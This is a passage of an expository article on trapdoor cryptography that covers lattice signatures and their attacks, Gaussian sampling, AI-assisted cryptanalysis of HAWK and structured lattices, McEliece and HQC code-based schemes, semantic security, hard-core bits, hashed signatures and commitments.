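The owner of A can also sign messages. A hash function turns the message into a random-looking vector u, and the signature is a column x of small whole numbers with Ax = u modulo q. Anyone can check that the numbers are small and that the equation holds. To sign u = 13, the owner could write 13 in binary as z = (1, 0, 1, 1), which satisfies Gz = 13, and multiply z by the stacked matrix. The result, x = (1, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1), is valid because 5 − 11 + 12 + 10 + 13 = 29, which equals 13 modulo q.

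This signature also leaks information about its owner's trapdoor. Its last four entries are z and its first two are Rz, so each signature gives error-free linear equations for R. After four signatures with independent values of z, anyone can solve for the whole trapdoor.

The first lattice signatures leaked the secret basis more subtly. In GGH signatures and NTRUSign, a more compact relative, a hash function turns the message into a target point, and the signer uses the good basis to round it to a nearby lattice point. With the basis (4, 1) and (−1, 3), the difference between target and signature always falls in a parallelogram whose sides are the two secret vectors, with corners at (1.5, 2), (2.5, −1), (−1.5, −2) and (−2.5, 1). Each signature reveals one point in this parallelogram, so many signatures together reveal its shape.

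In hundreds of dimensions nobody can see such a shape by plotting points. Phong Nguyen and Regev showed in 2006 how to find it anyway:

1. The attacker measures how far the differences spread in each direction and rescales space so that the spread is equal everywhere. The slanted box becomes a cube, though its orientation is still unknown.
2. For any direction, the attacker can average the fourth power of the distance that the points extend along it. This average is lowest along the cube's own axes, so the attacker starts from a random direction and moves downhill until it stops falling.
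3. Undoing the rescaling turns the axis into an approximate secret vector, and rounding its entries usually makes it exact.

Their first experiments recovered the key of NTRUSign-251, a version proposed for standardisation, from about 90,000 signatures. They reduced this to about 400 by exploiting symmetries of the scheme's lattice. The designers had also proposed adding a small disturbance to each signature, but in 2012 Léo Ducas and Nguyen used several thousand signatures to break a version with that protection.

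### Gaussian sampling

In 2008 Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published a repair with a proof. Their signer chooses a lattice point v near the target t at random, rather than rounding to a fixed one. The probability of choosing v is proportional to exp(−π‖v − t‖²/σ²), where ‖v − t‖ is the distance between the two points and σ sets the typical spread. This distribution depends on the lattice, the target and σ, but not on which basis the signer used.

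For each basis vector in turn, the procedure computes the exact coefficient and then draws a whole number from a bell-shaped distribution around it. The result follows the formula only if σ is somewhat larger than the longest basis vector, where each vector's length is measured after removing its overlap with the earlier ones. Someone with a bad basis can run the same procedure, but only with a σ so large that the signatures land too far from their targets to pass the check.

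The proof that these signatures leak nothing is similar to the one for hashed challenges in RSA. A person without the trapdoor can draw a short random x and then compute u = Ax. For a suitable σ, the pairs (u, x) have almost exactly the same distribution as random targets with genuine signatures. If the hash function is modeled as random, an attacker could therefore have produced all the pairs alone and learns nothing from seeing them.

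The guarantee covers only one signature for each target. Two different signatures x and x′ for the same u satisfy A(x − x′) = 0, and outsiders should be unable to find a short vector with that property. Rabin's function has the same weakness. Signers avoid it by repeating the earlier signature or by mixing fresh random data into the hash each time.

Micciancio and Peikert's gadget trapdoor needs an extra step to hide R, because even if z is Gaussian, multiplying it by the stacked matrix stretches it in directions that depend on R. The signer first picks a random short vector p whose spread is widest where the stretched vector's is narrowest. It then solves Gz = u − Ap for z, multiplies z by the stacked matrix, and adds p. The sum has a round distribution that doesn't reveal R.

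FN-DSA, a signature standard from the American standards institute NIST, originally called Falcon, uses this kind of sampling. The secret consists of four polynomials f, g, F and G with small coefficients, which satisfy fG − gF = q and form a good basis. The public key is the quotient h = g/f modulo q. *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme* (2026) bases the scheme's security on two assumptions: that nobody can tell such an h from a random polynomial, and that more conventional lattice problems, including LWE, are hard.

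### Structured lattices

Using polynomials saves space in storing the matrix A. In the arithmetic these standards use, multiplying a polynomial by X shifts its coefficients one place and changes the sign of the one that wraps around, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−4, 1, 2, 3). Each block of A therefore consists of shifted copies of one row, with these sign changes, and a 256-by-256 block takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 65,536. The degree n of this structure is 256, and its rank k is the number of blocks along one side of the matrix.

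LWE with such blocks is called Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE if there is only one block. Module-LWE underlies ML-KEM, which encrypts keys, and the signature standard ML-DSA. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), Module-LWE makes keys about ten times smaller, but they are still large. Patton and Schwabe note that setting up a key with the middle version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve method.

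Regev's kind of guarantee carries over only in part. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the theorems for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE start from the hardest problems on structured lattices, not on lattices in general. If the repeating pattern gives an attacker an advantage, those problems might be easy too. The best practical attacks have ignored the pattern, but in 2026 AI systems helped find attacks that use it.

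### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a candidate for an additional NIST signature standard. To recover its secret key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already studied how an extra symmetry, or nontrivial automorphism, would help an attacker. Such a symmetry maps the lattice onto itself in a less obvious way than reversing every vector. Earlier work had proved that finding one efficiently would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently.

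The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes about 60 hours of work by a group of cooperating agents, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second made it work. The attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a practice target for attackers, and the sizes meant for actual use remain out of reach because the attack still takes exponential time. But restoring the intended security would require keys twice as long, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. Its designers withdrew it, according to the security company Keyfactor.

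The person supervising the agents was not an expert in lattice cryptography, but checking the result was manageable because the attack runs from start to finish. For a separate finding about the AES cipher, nobody could run the method in full, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### Quantum attacks on LWE

Quantum attacks on LWE often rely on solving the dihedral coset problem. The solver receives quantum states, each combining two numbers that differ by the same secret amount, and must find that amount. On 31 July 2026, Daniel Simon, whose early work helped lead to Shor's algorithm, posted a draft that claimed to solve the problem in polynomial time. About two weeks later, according to Keyfactor, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his approach could not lead to an efficient solution. Simon has since posted a revised draft.

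Other algorithms solve versions of the problem in quasi-polynomial time, such as n to the power log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) in conversation with the paper's author. The algorithm uses a quasi-polynomial number of quantum states, but the known translation from LWE supplies only a polynomial number, so the algorithm does not break LWE. The algorithm in *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) also needs more states than the translation supplies.

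Anthropic's release of 30 November went further for structured lattices. One of its four papers, which drew on unreleased Claude models, gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that includes Micciancio, Peikert, Nguyen and Vaikuntanathan, had received the results two weeks earlier and published a review on the day of the release.

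CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is 2 to the power of a constant times (log₂ n)². Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² only from 64 to 81, whereas the exponent of an exponential attack would roughly double. Designers who relied on larger n would therefore gain much less security than they had believed.

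ML-KEM and ML-DSA do not work that way. They keep n at 256 and add blocks to reach higher security levels, which raises k and makes the new attack more expensive. Even for the smallest versions, CIRG puts the cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Taking the formula at face value, the constant in front of (log₂ n)² = 64 would have to be well over 15. Existing attacks cost vastly less and are already far beyond practical reach. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of quantum bits, whereas CIRG's figure counts operations.)

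FN-DSA, by contrast, reaches its higher security level by increasing n from 512 to 1024, and CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs does not cover it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, considers these degrees much too small for the attack as well. He recommends no immediate change to systems that use any of the three schemes, though he thinks cryptographers should reassess the schemes' strength.

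CIRG's estimate is for the attack as it now stands, after some optimisation with AI models. It does not set a lower bound on the resources a better attack would need. The group expects improvements soon, but it is unknown whether they will reduce the resources needed at n = 256. Outsiders cannot test such claims by running the attack, as they could with HAWK. According to The Free Press Journal, Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that findings of this kind are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet.

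A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) assumes the tensor-contraction theorem stated in preprints on elliptic curves and on the disputed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Smart credits the paper's text to ChatGPT "with a lot of prompting". If the theorem holds, some forms of structured LWE with very small errors can be solved in subexponential time. The attack would help only at astronomically large sizes, as was the case for the refutation itself.

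The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised it in unstructured ones. The company found no improved quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, and its other three papers supported their security. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence. A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was thorough, and the group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. It also wants NIST to standardise more public-key systems of different designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient, so that one mathematical discovery cannot undermine all of them.

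## Trapdoors from error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that its recipient can repair errors made in transmission. The recipient can do this quickly if the code was designed for it, but nobody knows a fast method for a code without visible structure. In 1978 Robert McEliece used this difference to build a public-key system. The key's owner disguises a well-designed code as a random one, and the trapdoor is the ability to decode it quickly. In 2026 cryptanalysts learned to see through much of the disguise.

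### Codes and decoders

A linear code is a set of n-bit words, called codewords, in which the sum of any two, modulo 2, is also in the set. A generator matrix lists k codewords, one per row, and a sender encodes a k-bit message by adding the rows that correspond to the 1s in the message. A decoder takes a word that may contain errors and returns the nearest codeword.

Richard Hamming's code from 1950 carries 4 bits in 7 and corrects one error. The message goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The other three bits are chosen to give an even number of 1s in each of these groups:

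- check 1: positions 1, 3, 5, 7
- check 2: positions 2, 3, 6, 7
- check 4: positions 4, 5, 6, 7

If one bit flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. For example, an error in position 6 makes checks 2 and 4 fail, while check 1 still passes.

### McEliece's scheme

The owner disguises a code by multiplying its generator matrix G on the left by a random invertible matrix S, which mixes the rows, and on the right by a permutation matrix P, which reorders the columns. The public key is the product SGP, and the owner keeps S, G and P secret.

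For the Hamming code, let S add the second row to the first, the third to the second and the fourth to the third, and let P put the columns in the order 4, 7, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3:

| Row | G | SG | SGP (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1110000 | 0111100 | 1000111 |
| 2 | 1001100 | 1100110 | 0011110 |
| 3 | 0101010 | 1000011 | 0111000 |
| 4 | 1101001 | 1101001 | 1110100 |

To encrypt 1101, the sender adds the first, second and fourth public rows, which gives 0101101, and then flips one bit at random. Flipping the fourth gives the ciphertext 0100101. The owner decrypts it as follows:

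1. **Undo P.** Returning the bits to their original positions gives 0110001. This moves the error but doesn't create new ones.
2. **Decode.** Checks 2 and 4 fail, so the error is in position 6. The corrected word is 0110011, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 contain 1011.
3. **Undo S.** The matrix S turns a message (a, b, c, d) into (a, a + b, b + c, c + d). Working backwards from 1011 gives a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, which is the message 1101.

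The ciphertext has the form mA + e, as in LWE, but the arithmetic is modulo 2 and the error vector is sparse rather than small.

### Why real systems use Goppa codes

The toy key provides no security, because an outsider can flip each of the seven bits in turn and see which flip produces a codeword. A secure system needs a code that corrects many errors and comes from a family too large to search. McEliece chose binary Goppa codes. The owner picks n different elements α₁, …, αₙ of a finite field with 2ᵐ elements, and a polynomial g(z) of degree t that has no repeated roots and is nonzero at every αᵢ. A word belongs to the code if the sum of 1/(z − αᵢ), over the positions i where the word has a 1, is zero modulo g(z). Anyone who knows g and the αᵢ can quickly correct up to t errors.

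Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) gives McEliece's suggested values as m = 10 and t = 50, which produce 1,024-bit codewords that carry 524 message bits. According to *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), there are about 10¹⁴⁹ possible polynomials g and about 2²⁸⁴ ways to place 50 errors.

Information-set decoding is much faster than trying them all. The attacker picks 524 positions and hopes that none contains an error. If none does, and the equations for those positions are independent, solving them gives the message. With McEliece's original parameters, a random choice avoids all 50 errors about once in 2⁵⁴ attempts. Refinements of this method made those parameters breakable in 2008. Longer codes with more errors restore security, because the work required for information-set decoding still grows exponentially with the number of errors.

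### Two assumptions

An argument for McEliece's security can start from two assumptions, which *On the matrix code of quadratic relationships for a Goppa code* (2023) states separately:

- **Decoding is hard.** Nobody can efficiently correct t random errors in a random linear code.
- **The disguise holds.** No efficient test can tell the public matrix of a Goppa code from a random matrix.

Suppose someone has a program that decrypts McEliece messages and tries it on messages encoded with a random matrix. If it still works, it decodes random codes. If it fails, the failure can be used to distinguish McEliece matrices from random ones. A working attack therefore refutes at least one of the assumptions.

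The converse fails, because a test that recognises Goppa codes, known as a distinguisher, refutes the second assumption but may not help with decoding. The designers of Classic McEliece, the modern version of the system, therefore assume only that its encryption is one-way.

One-wayness does not guarantee security against an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Classic McEliece*, list the "reaction attacks" that Hall, Goldberg and Schneier published in 1999. The attacker flips one bit of a ciphertext and sees whether the recipient can still decrypt it. Decoding fails if the bit was correct, because the ciphertext now has t + 1 errors, and succeeds if the bit was an error, because only t − 1 remain. Repeating this for each bit reveals the message but not the key. To prevent this, Classic McEliece adds a layer that conceals whether decoding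 succeeded.

### How distinguishers work

Goppa codes are related to Reed–Solomon codes, in which the entries of a codeword are the values of a low-degree polynomial at fixed points. Multiplying two such codewords position by position gives the values of another fairly low-degree polynomial. If the polynomials have degree at most 9, the products have degree at most 18, so they span at most 19 dimensions. In a random code of the same dimension, 10, the 55 pairwise products of basis codewords, including squares, usually span 55 dimensions if the code is long enough.

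Attackers have used this kind of structure to break most proposals to replace Goppa codes with more compact codes. A Goppa code contains only those words of a (slightly generalised) Reed–Solomon code whose entries are all 0 or 1, and this restriction hides most of the structure. A distinguisher from around 2010 could detect the structure only in codes with very little redundancy, so it did not work on standard keys.

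Randriambololona's *The syzygy distinguisher* (2024) gave the first subexponential test, which applies to the codes in Classic McEliece. In 2025 the Classic McEliece team replied that the system's security analysis did not rely on indistinguishability, and that the test required far more computation than any security level they claimed.

The argument that telling a Goppa code's public matrix from a random one takes too much computation held until August 2026, when *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) gave a much faster test. The columns of the public matrix, read as points in space, all lie on a hidden curve. The test sets one column aside and finds polynomials that vanish to high order at all the others. On the curve, such a polynomial has more zeros than its degree allows unless it vanishes everywhere, so it must also vanish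 at the missing column. The columns of a random matrix don't lie on such a curve, and the polynomials often fail to vanish at the missing column. The paper proves that the test works, whereas earlier distinguishers for these parameters depended on unproved predictions.

They also describe a decryption method that adds the ciphertext to the matrix as another row and tests each position for an error. The method flagged every position with an error in 1,769 of 1,800 partial experiments, according to Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*. They could not run the whole attack on a suitable binary Goppa code, because even the smallest such code requires solving a linear system of dimension about 2²⁷.

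### From recognising a key to recovering it

In June 2026, Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues attacked the secret key itself in *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem*. They recovered several challenge keys published by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), including one meant to offer 248-bit security. They also recovered a key for CFS, a signature scheme based on Goppa codes, in 14 hours. CFS has to use codes that correct only a small number of errors, t (nine here), because only about one word in t! is close enough to a codeword to decode, and a signer must keep changing the message's hash until one works. The abstract first said that the attack "breaks the scheme", but the researchers soon reworded it and explained that Classic McEliece's parameters were not broken.

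Hemmert and Wiemers (2025), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), had published another distinguisher, which Hemmert (2026) extended to key recovery. That attack still required far more computation than the intended security level. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, combined key recovery with the faster test. The attack uses the polynomials to reconstruct a small piece of the hidden curve, then uses that piece to recover the αᵢ and the rest of the key.

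| Method | Result | Estimated operations for Classic McEliece | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-set decoding | Reads one message | 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ | Long-studied generic attack |
| Hemmert | Recovers the key | 2²⁹⁸ to 2⁶⁹¹ | Conjecture |
| Ghoshal and colleagues | Recognises a Goppa code | 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ | Proof, for recognition |
| Vedenev | Recovers the key | 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ | Heuristic assumptions |

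Nobody can carry out these attacks on standard keys. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that their test would need between 13 and 380 exabytes of storage, though they did not try to reduce this, and Vedenev's figures leave out the work of accessing memory. But larger keys would help much less than their designers expected. Moving from the smallest parameters to the largest multiplies the work needed for information-set decoding by 2¹³⁶, but multiplies the work needed for the new test by only 2¹⁰.

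Vedenev's result also matters more than a distinguisher, because an attacker who recovers the key can read every message. Its weak point is the extrapolation from small codes. In *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, Apon (2026) found that experiments contradicted an independence assumption in the first version of the attack. Vedenev has since revised the attack and says the objection no longer applies. The new version solved three TII challenges, two of them previously unsolved. Anyone can check a recovered challenge key, but that does not show that the assumptions hold at standard sizes. If they do, Classic McEliece is less secure than claimed, though nobody can yet exploit the gap.

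### Niederreiter's version

In 1986 Harald Niederreiter proposed publishing a scrambled list of the code's checks instead of its generator matrix. The plaintext is the error pattern itself, and the ciphertext, called the syndrome, shows which checks fail. With the Hamming code, an error in position 6 gives a three-bit syndrome instead of a damaged seven-bit word. Breaking this version is as hard as breaking McEliece's if both use the same code. Niederreiter suggested Reed–Solomon codes, which proved insecure. Classic McEliece uses his format with Goppa codes.

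### HQC

HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) makes its code and decoder public instead of disguising the code, and its secret is a pair of sparse bit vectors. At the lowest security level, each vector has 17,669 bits, and only 66 of them are 1s. The vectors multiply like the polynomials in structured lattices, except that the coefficients are bits and terms don't change sign when they wrap around.

The owner publishes a random vector h and s = x + hy, where x and y are the sparse secrets. To encrypt m, the sender turns it into a codeword C(m), picks three more sparse vectors r₁, r₂ and e, and sends

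u = r₁ + hr₂ and v = C(m) + sr₂ + e.

The owner computes v + uy. The two copies of hyr₂ cancel modulo 2, leaving

C(m) + xr₂ + r₁y + e.

Products of sparse vectors are less sparse than the vectors themselves, so about a third of the bits in this word are wrong. The code can still correct them because it spreads 128 message bits over more than 17,000. The term sr₂ makes v look random to an outsider, so the public decoder does not help them recover the message.

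HQC does assume that s is indistinguishable from random to anyone who doesn't know x and y. But s hides noise rather than an algebraic code, so the curve-based attacks on Goppa codes do not apply. An attacker might instead exploit the repeating pattern that makes HQC's keys compact, a risk it shares with structured lattices.

### Sizes and standards

The name mceliece460896 stands for codewords of 4,608 bits with 96 errors. With m = 13 there are 13 × 96 = 1,248 checks, so a syndrome takes 156 bytes. The public key, after removing a part that is the same for everyone, is a table of 1,248 by 3,360 bits, or about half a megabyte. HQC's sizes follow similarly from the lengths of its vectors:

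| System | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| mceliece460896 | 524,160 | 156 |
| HQC-3, same target level | 4,514 | 8,978 |
| mceliece8192128 | 1,357,824 | 208 |
| HQC-5, same target level | 7,237 | 14,421 |

NIST selected HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and passed over Classic McEliece. Ivezic reports that NIST cited Classic McEliece's large keys and limited interest in using it, but did not question its security. As of August 2026, NIST had not published the HQC standard, and it plans to publish the final version in 2027.

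ISO adopted Classic McEliece in June 2026 but left out its smallest parameter set. The BSI had recommended the system since 2020 and in 2021 counted it among the "most conservative choices", according to *The McEliece cryptosystem*. By early October 2026, the BSI was advising against new deployments (Ivezic 2026, *Classic McEliece*). The VPN provider Mullvad pairs Classic McEliece with ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to break both.

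### What the secret is in each family

| System | Public key | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Rabin | Product N (and, for RSA, an exponent) | The prime factors of N |
| Lattice trapdoors | Long basis, or a random-looking matrix | A short basis, or a matrix with small entries |
| McEliece, Niederreiter | Scrambled Goppa code | The structure that makes decoding fast |
| HQC | h and x + hy | The sparse vectors x and y |

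The families differ in whether a public key gives evidence that someone holds a trapdoor. Every composite number has factors, whether or not anyone knows them. A random matrix of the right size almost certainly has a gadget trapdoor too, so inspecting a lattice matrix cannot show whether someone built it around one. But hardly any random matrices generate Goppa codes, so identifying one that does is strong evidence that somebody constructed it and may know how to decode it, even if the distinguisher used to identify it cannot recover the secret.

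## Encryption, signatures and commitments: who can produce and who can check

A trapdoor permutation f can be used for both encryption and signatures. In encryption, anyone can compute f to produce a ciphertext, but only the owner of the trapdoor can read it. In a signature scheme, only the owner can produce a signature, by inverting f, and anyone can check it by computing f. Commitments, such as sealed bids in an auction, don't require anyone to invert f, and someone who knows the trapdoor can cheat.

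### Why a bare trapdoor permutation is not secure encryption

Encrypting a message m as f(m) lets an eavesdropper check guesses. With the toy RSA key N = 3233 and e = 17, the message 65 always becomes 2790, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 65 can encrypt 65 with the public key and compare. If the message can only be yes or no, one test reveals it. The function may still be one-way, because that property concerns random inputs, and real messages are rarely random.

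In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) raised two further objections. The first is that a function that is hard to invert on random inputs might be easy to invert on English sentences. Rabin's proof does not rule this out, because it does not hold when all inputs follow a recognisable pattern. The second is that a function may reveal part of its input while hiding the rest. Katz, Cardenas and colleagues (2004) give a simple example in *Lecture 2*. If f is a trapdoor permutation, so is the function that copies the first half of its input unchanged and applies f to the second half. If a sender puts the message in the first half and random padding in the second, the encryption is random but anyone can read the message.

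The function determines which bits leak. Among the powers of 2 modulo 23, deciding whether an exponent is odd is as hard as finding the exponent. But the powers of 5 run through all 22 nonzero remainders modulo 23, and deciding this is easy for them because the eleventh power of the value is 1 if the exponent is even and 22 if it is odd. According to Goldwasser and Micali, Lipton found that a protocol for playing poker over the telephone let players easily compute one bit of information about hidden cards.

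### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, set a stricter goal: an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext should learn nothing about the message. Cryptographers usually test for this with a game:

1. The attacker receives a freshly generated public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
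3. A referee flips a coin to pick one of them and encrypts it.
4. The attacker sees the ciphertext and guesses which message it contains.

Encryption is semantically secure if every efficient attacker who tries to guess which of two chosen messages was encrypted has at most a negligible advantage over a coin flip. Deterministic encryption always fails, because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

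The term originally referred to a requirement that sounds stronger. Someone who sees the ciphertext should be no better at guessing any property of the message than someone who knows only how likely each message is. If 90% of replies are "yes", an outsider can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "yes", and seeing the ciphertext should not raise that figure. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme that passes the game also meets this requirement. If ciphertexts helped someone guess a property, that person's guesses would follow different patterns for the two messages in some pairs. An attacker could find such a pair by sampling and use the difference to win the game.

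Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. With N = 77, the sender encrypts 0 as the square of a random number modulo 77, and 1 as the negative of such a square. For example, 10² = 100 leaves 23 modulo 77, so 23 can encrypt 0 and 77 − 23 = 54 can encrypt 1. The owner, who knows the factor 7, sees that 23 leaves 2 modulo 7, which is a square there, while 54 leaves 5, which is not. For large N, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors. Each bit has many possible encryptions, so an eavesdropper can't test a guess by encrypting it and comparing the results, but each encrypted bit is a number as long as N.

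### Hard-core bits

A more general repair can be built from any trapdoor permutation f. A hard-core bit of f is easy to compute from x, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from f(x) with more than a negligible advantage over a coin flip. The sender can use this bit to mask a one-bit message.

Blum and Micali had found a hard-core bit for discrete exponentiation, and others had found them for RSA and Rabin's function. Yao had a method for any one-way permutation, but it cut the input into pieces so short that, at practical sizes, an attacker could invert the function on each piece by trying every possibility. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a hard-core bit that works for every one-way function, using a public random string r as long as the input x. The bit is the inner product of x and r modulo 2, written ⟨x, r⟩. The prover in Hopper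 and Blum's pencil-and-paper protocol makes the same even-or-odd count.

To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks a fresh random x and sends f(x) together with ⟨x, r⟩ + m modulo 2. In the toy RSA system, suppose the sender picks x = 65:

| | |
|---|---|
| x | 000001000001 |
| r | 101100011011 |

The last position is the only one where both strings have a 1, so the mask is 1. To send m = 1, the sender adds the mask to m modulo 2, gets 0, and transmits (2790, 0). The owner recovers 65 from 2790, computes the mask again, and adds it to 0 to get 1.

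Katz and colleagues prove this scheme semantically secure by showing that anyone who could read such messages more often than chance allows could also predict the hard-core bit more often than chance allows. Given f(x) and r, they would attach a random bit α and treat the result as a ciphertext. If they read it as m, they would guess that ⟨x, r⟩ is α + m modulo 2. This guess would be right exactly as often as their reading.

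We still have to show that anyone who can predict ⟨x, r⟩ can also invert f. If a program always predicted it correctly, we could find the i-th bit of x by choosing the r whose only 1 is in position i. A program that sometimes errs might err on exactly those inputs. The inverter therefore runs it on a random r, then on the same r with the i-th bit flipped. If both outputs are correct, they differ exactly when the i-th bit of x is 1. Each input is random on its own, so a program that is right 90% of the time gets both right at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r very likely gives the correct bit.

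This version of the argument, which *Lecture 3* works through, needs a program that is right more than three-quarters of the time. For programs that do only slightly better than guessing, Goldreich and Levin build a list of candidates for x bit by bit, discarding any beginning that fits the program's answers too poorly. Only a limited number can fit well, so the list stays short, and the inverter finds x by computing f on each candidate. This is a decoding problem, because the program's answers for all possible r form a codeword for x with errors in nearly half its positions. Goldreich and Levin say that Peter Elias's comments on list decoding were crucial to an earlier version of this step.

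Semantic security does not protect a message from tampering. Anyone who intercepts (2790, 0) can change it to (2790, 1) without learning the message, and the owner will then decrypt it as 0 instead of 1. The ciphertext also gives the owner no evidence of who sent it. The owner can prove to others what the ciphertext contains by revealing x, since anyone can then compute f(x) and the mask.

### Signatures

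Diffie and Hellman proposed signing a message m by publishing σ = f⁻¹(m), which anyone can check by computing f(σ). But a forger can pick a signature first and use the public key to compute the message it signs. With the toy key, raising 65 to the public exponent modulo 3233 gives 2790, so 65 is a valid signature on 2790. The forger cannot choose the message this way, but a recipient who expects a random-looking number might accept it. A forger can also multiply RSA signatures to make new ones. Since 2 is a valid signature on 1752, 65 × 2 = 130 is a valid signature on 2790 × 1752, which is 3017 modulo 3233.

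The usual remedy is to hash the message before inverting. The owner publishes σ = f⁻¹(H(m)), where H is a public hash function, and anyone can check that f(σ) = H(m). A forger who starts from σ must now find a message whose hash equals f(σ), which a good hash function makes infeasible. H must also make it infeasible to find two messages with the same hash, because a signature on one would be valid for the other.

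Bellare and Rogaway (1996) pointed out in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* that these properties alone do not yield a proof of security. One standard filled most of the block with fixed bytes and put a 128-bit hash at the end. Signers therefore inverted RSA only on at most 2¹²⁸ highly structured numbers, while the assumption that RSA is one-way concerns random numbers. They knew of no attack on the standard, but preferred a scheme they had proposed earlier, the full domain hash, in which H spreads messages over the whole range of f.

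Their proof treats H as a random function that everyone must query. The forger may request signatures on any messages and wins by producing a valid signature on a new one. Suppose that some program does this. Someone who wants to invert f on a given y can run the program and answer its queries as follows:

- For most messages, they pick a random x and give f(x) as the hash, so they can supply x if the program requests a signature.
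- For one message, picked at random, they give y as the hash. If the program forges a signature on that message, the signature is f⁻¹(y).

The program might forge a signature on a different message, so the guarantee weakens as the number of queries grows. If the program can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes and the chance of inverting RSA is 2⁻⁶¹, the proof shows only that forgery succeeds at most about half the time. Bellare and Rogaway's improved scheme, PSS, mixes a fresh random seed into each hash, which makes the bound on forgery almost equal to the chance of inverting RSA. By their 1996 estimates, the full domain hash needed a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee that PSS gave with 1,024 bits.

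Real hash functions are not random functions. In *On the Generic Insecurity of the Full Domain Hash*, Dodis, Oliveira and Pietrzak showed that a proof cannot establish the security of these signatures with a real hash function if it treats f as a black box and uses only assumptions that a random permutation would also satisfy and that involve a limited number of inversions. This result is not an attack on RSA signatures with ordinary hash functions. *Replacing a Random Oracle* avoids the limitation with a hash function built by obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program does. The construction uses the code of f, so it does not treat f as a black box.

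### Commitments

*Trapdoor Commitment Schemes and Their Applications* (Fischlin, 2001) compares a commitment to a locked steel box. The sender locks a message in the box, gives the box to the receiver, and later supplies the key. The commitment is hiding if the receiver cannot learn the message before getting the key, and binding if the sender cannot change the message after handing over the box. In a sealed-bid auction, hiding keeps the bids secret until bidding closes, and binding stops bidders from revising their bids once they see the others.

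The encrypted bit above would work as a commitment. The sender publishes f(x) and the masked bit, and later reveals x. If f is one-to-one, no other x gives the same f(x), so the sender can't change the bit even with unlimited computing power. But the owner of the trapdoor can compute x from f(x) and read the bit before the sender reveals it.

The trapdoor has the opposite effect in the commitment scheme from *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992). The scheme uses two public elements g and h of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The trapdoor is the logarithm of h to the base g, which nobody should know. To commit to m, the sender picks a random r and publishes g^m · h^r. For example, take g = 2 and h = 9 in the group of powers of 2 modulo 23. To commit to m = 3 with r = 4, the sender computes 2³ ≡ 8 and 9⁴ ≡ 6, then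 publishes 8 × 6 = 48 ≡ 2 (mod 23).

Since 9 = 2⁵, a commitment to m is 2 to the power m + 5r, with exponents taken modulo 11. Every possible message has exactly one r that produces the commitment 2:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
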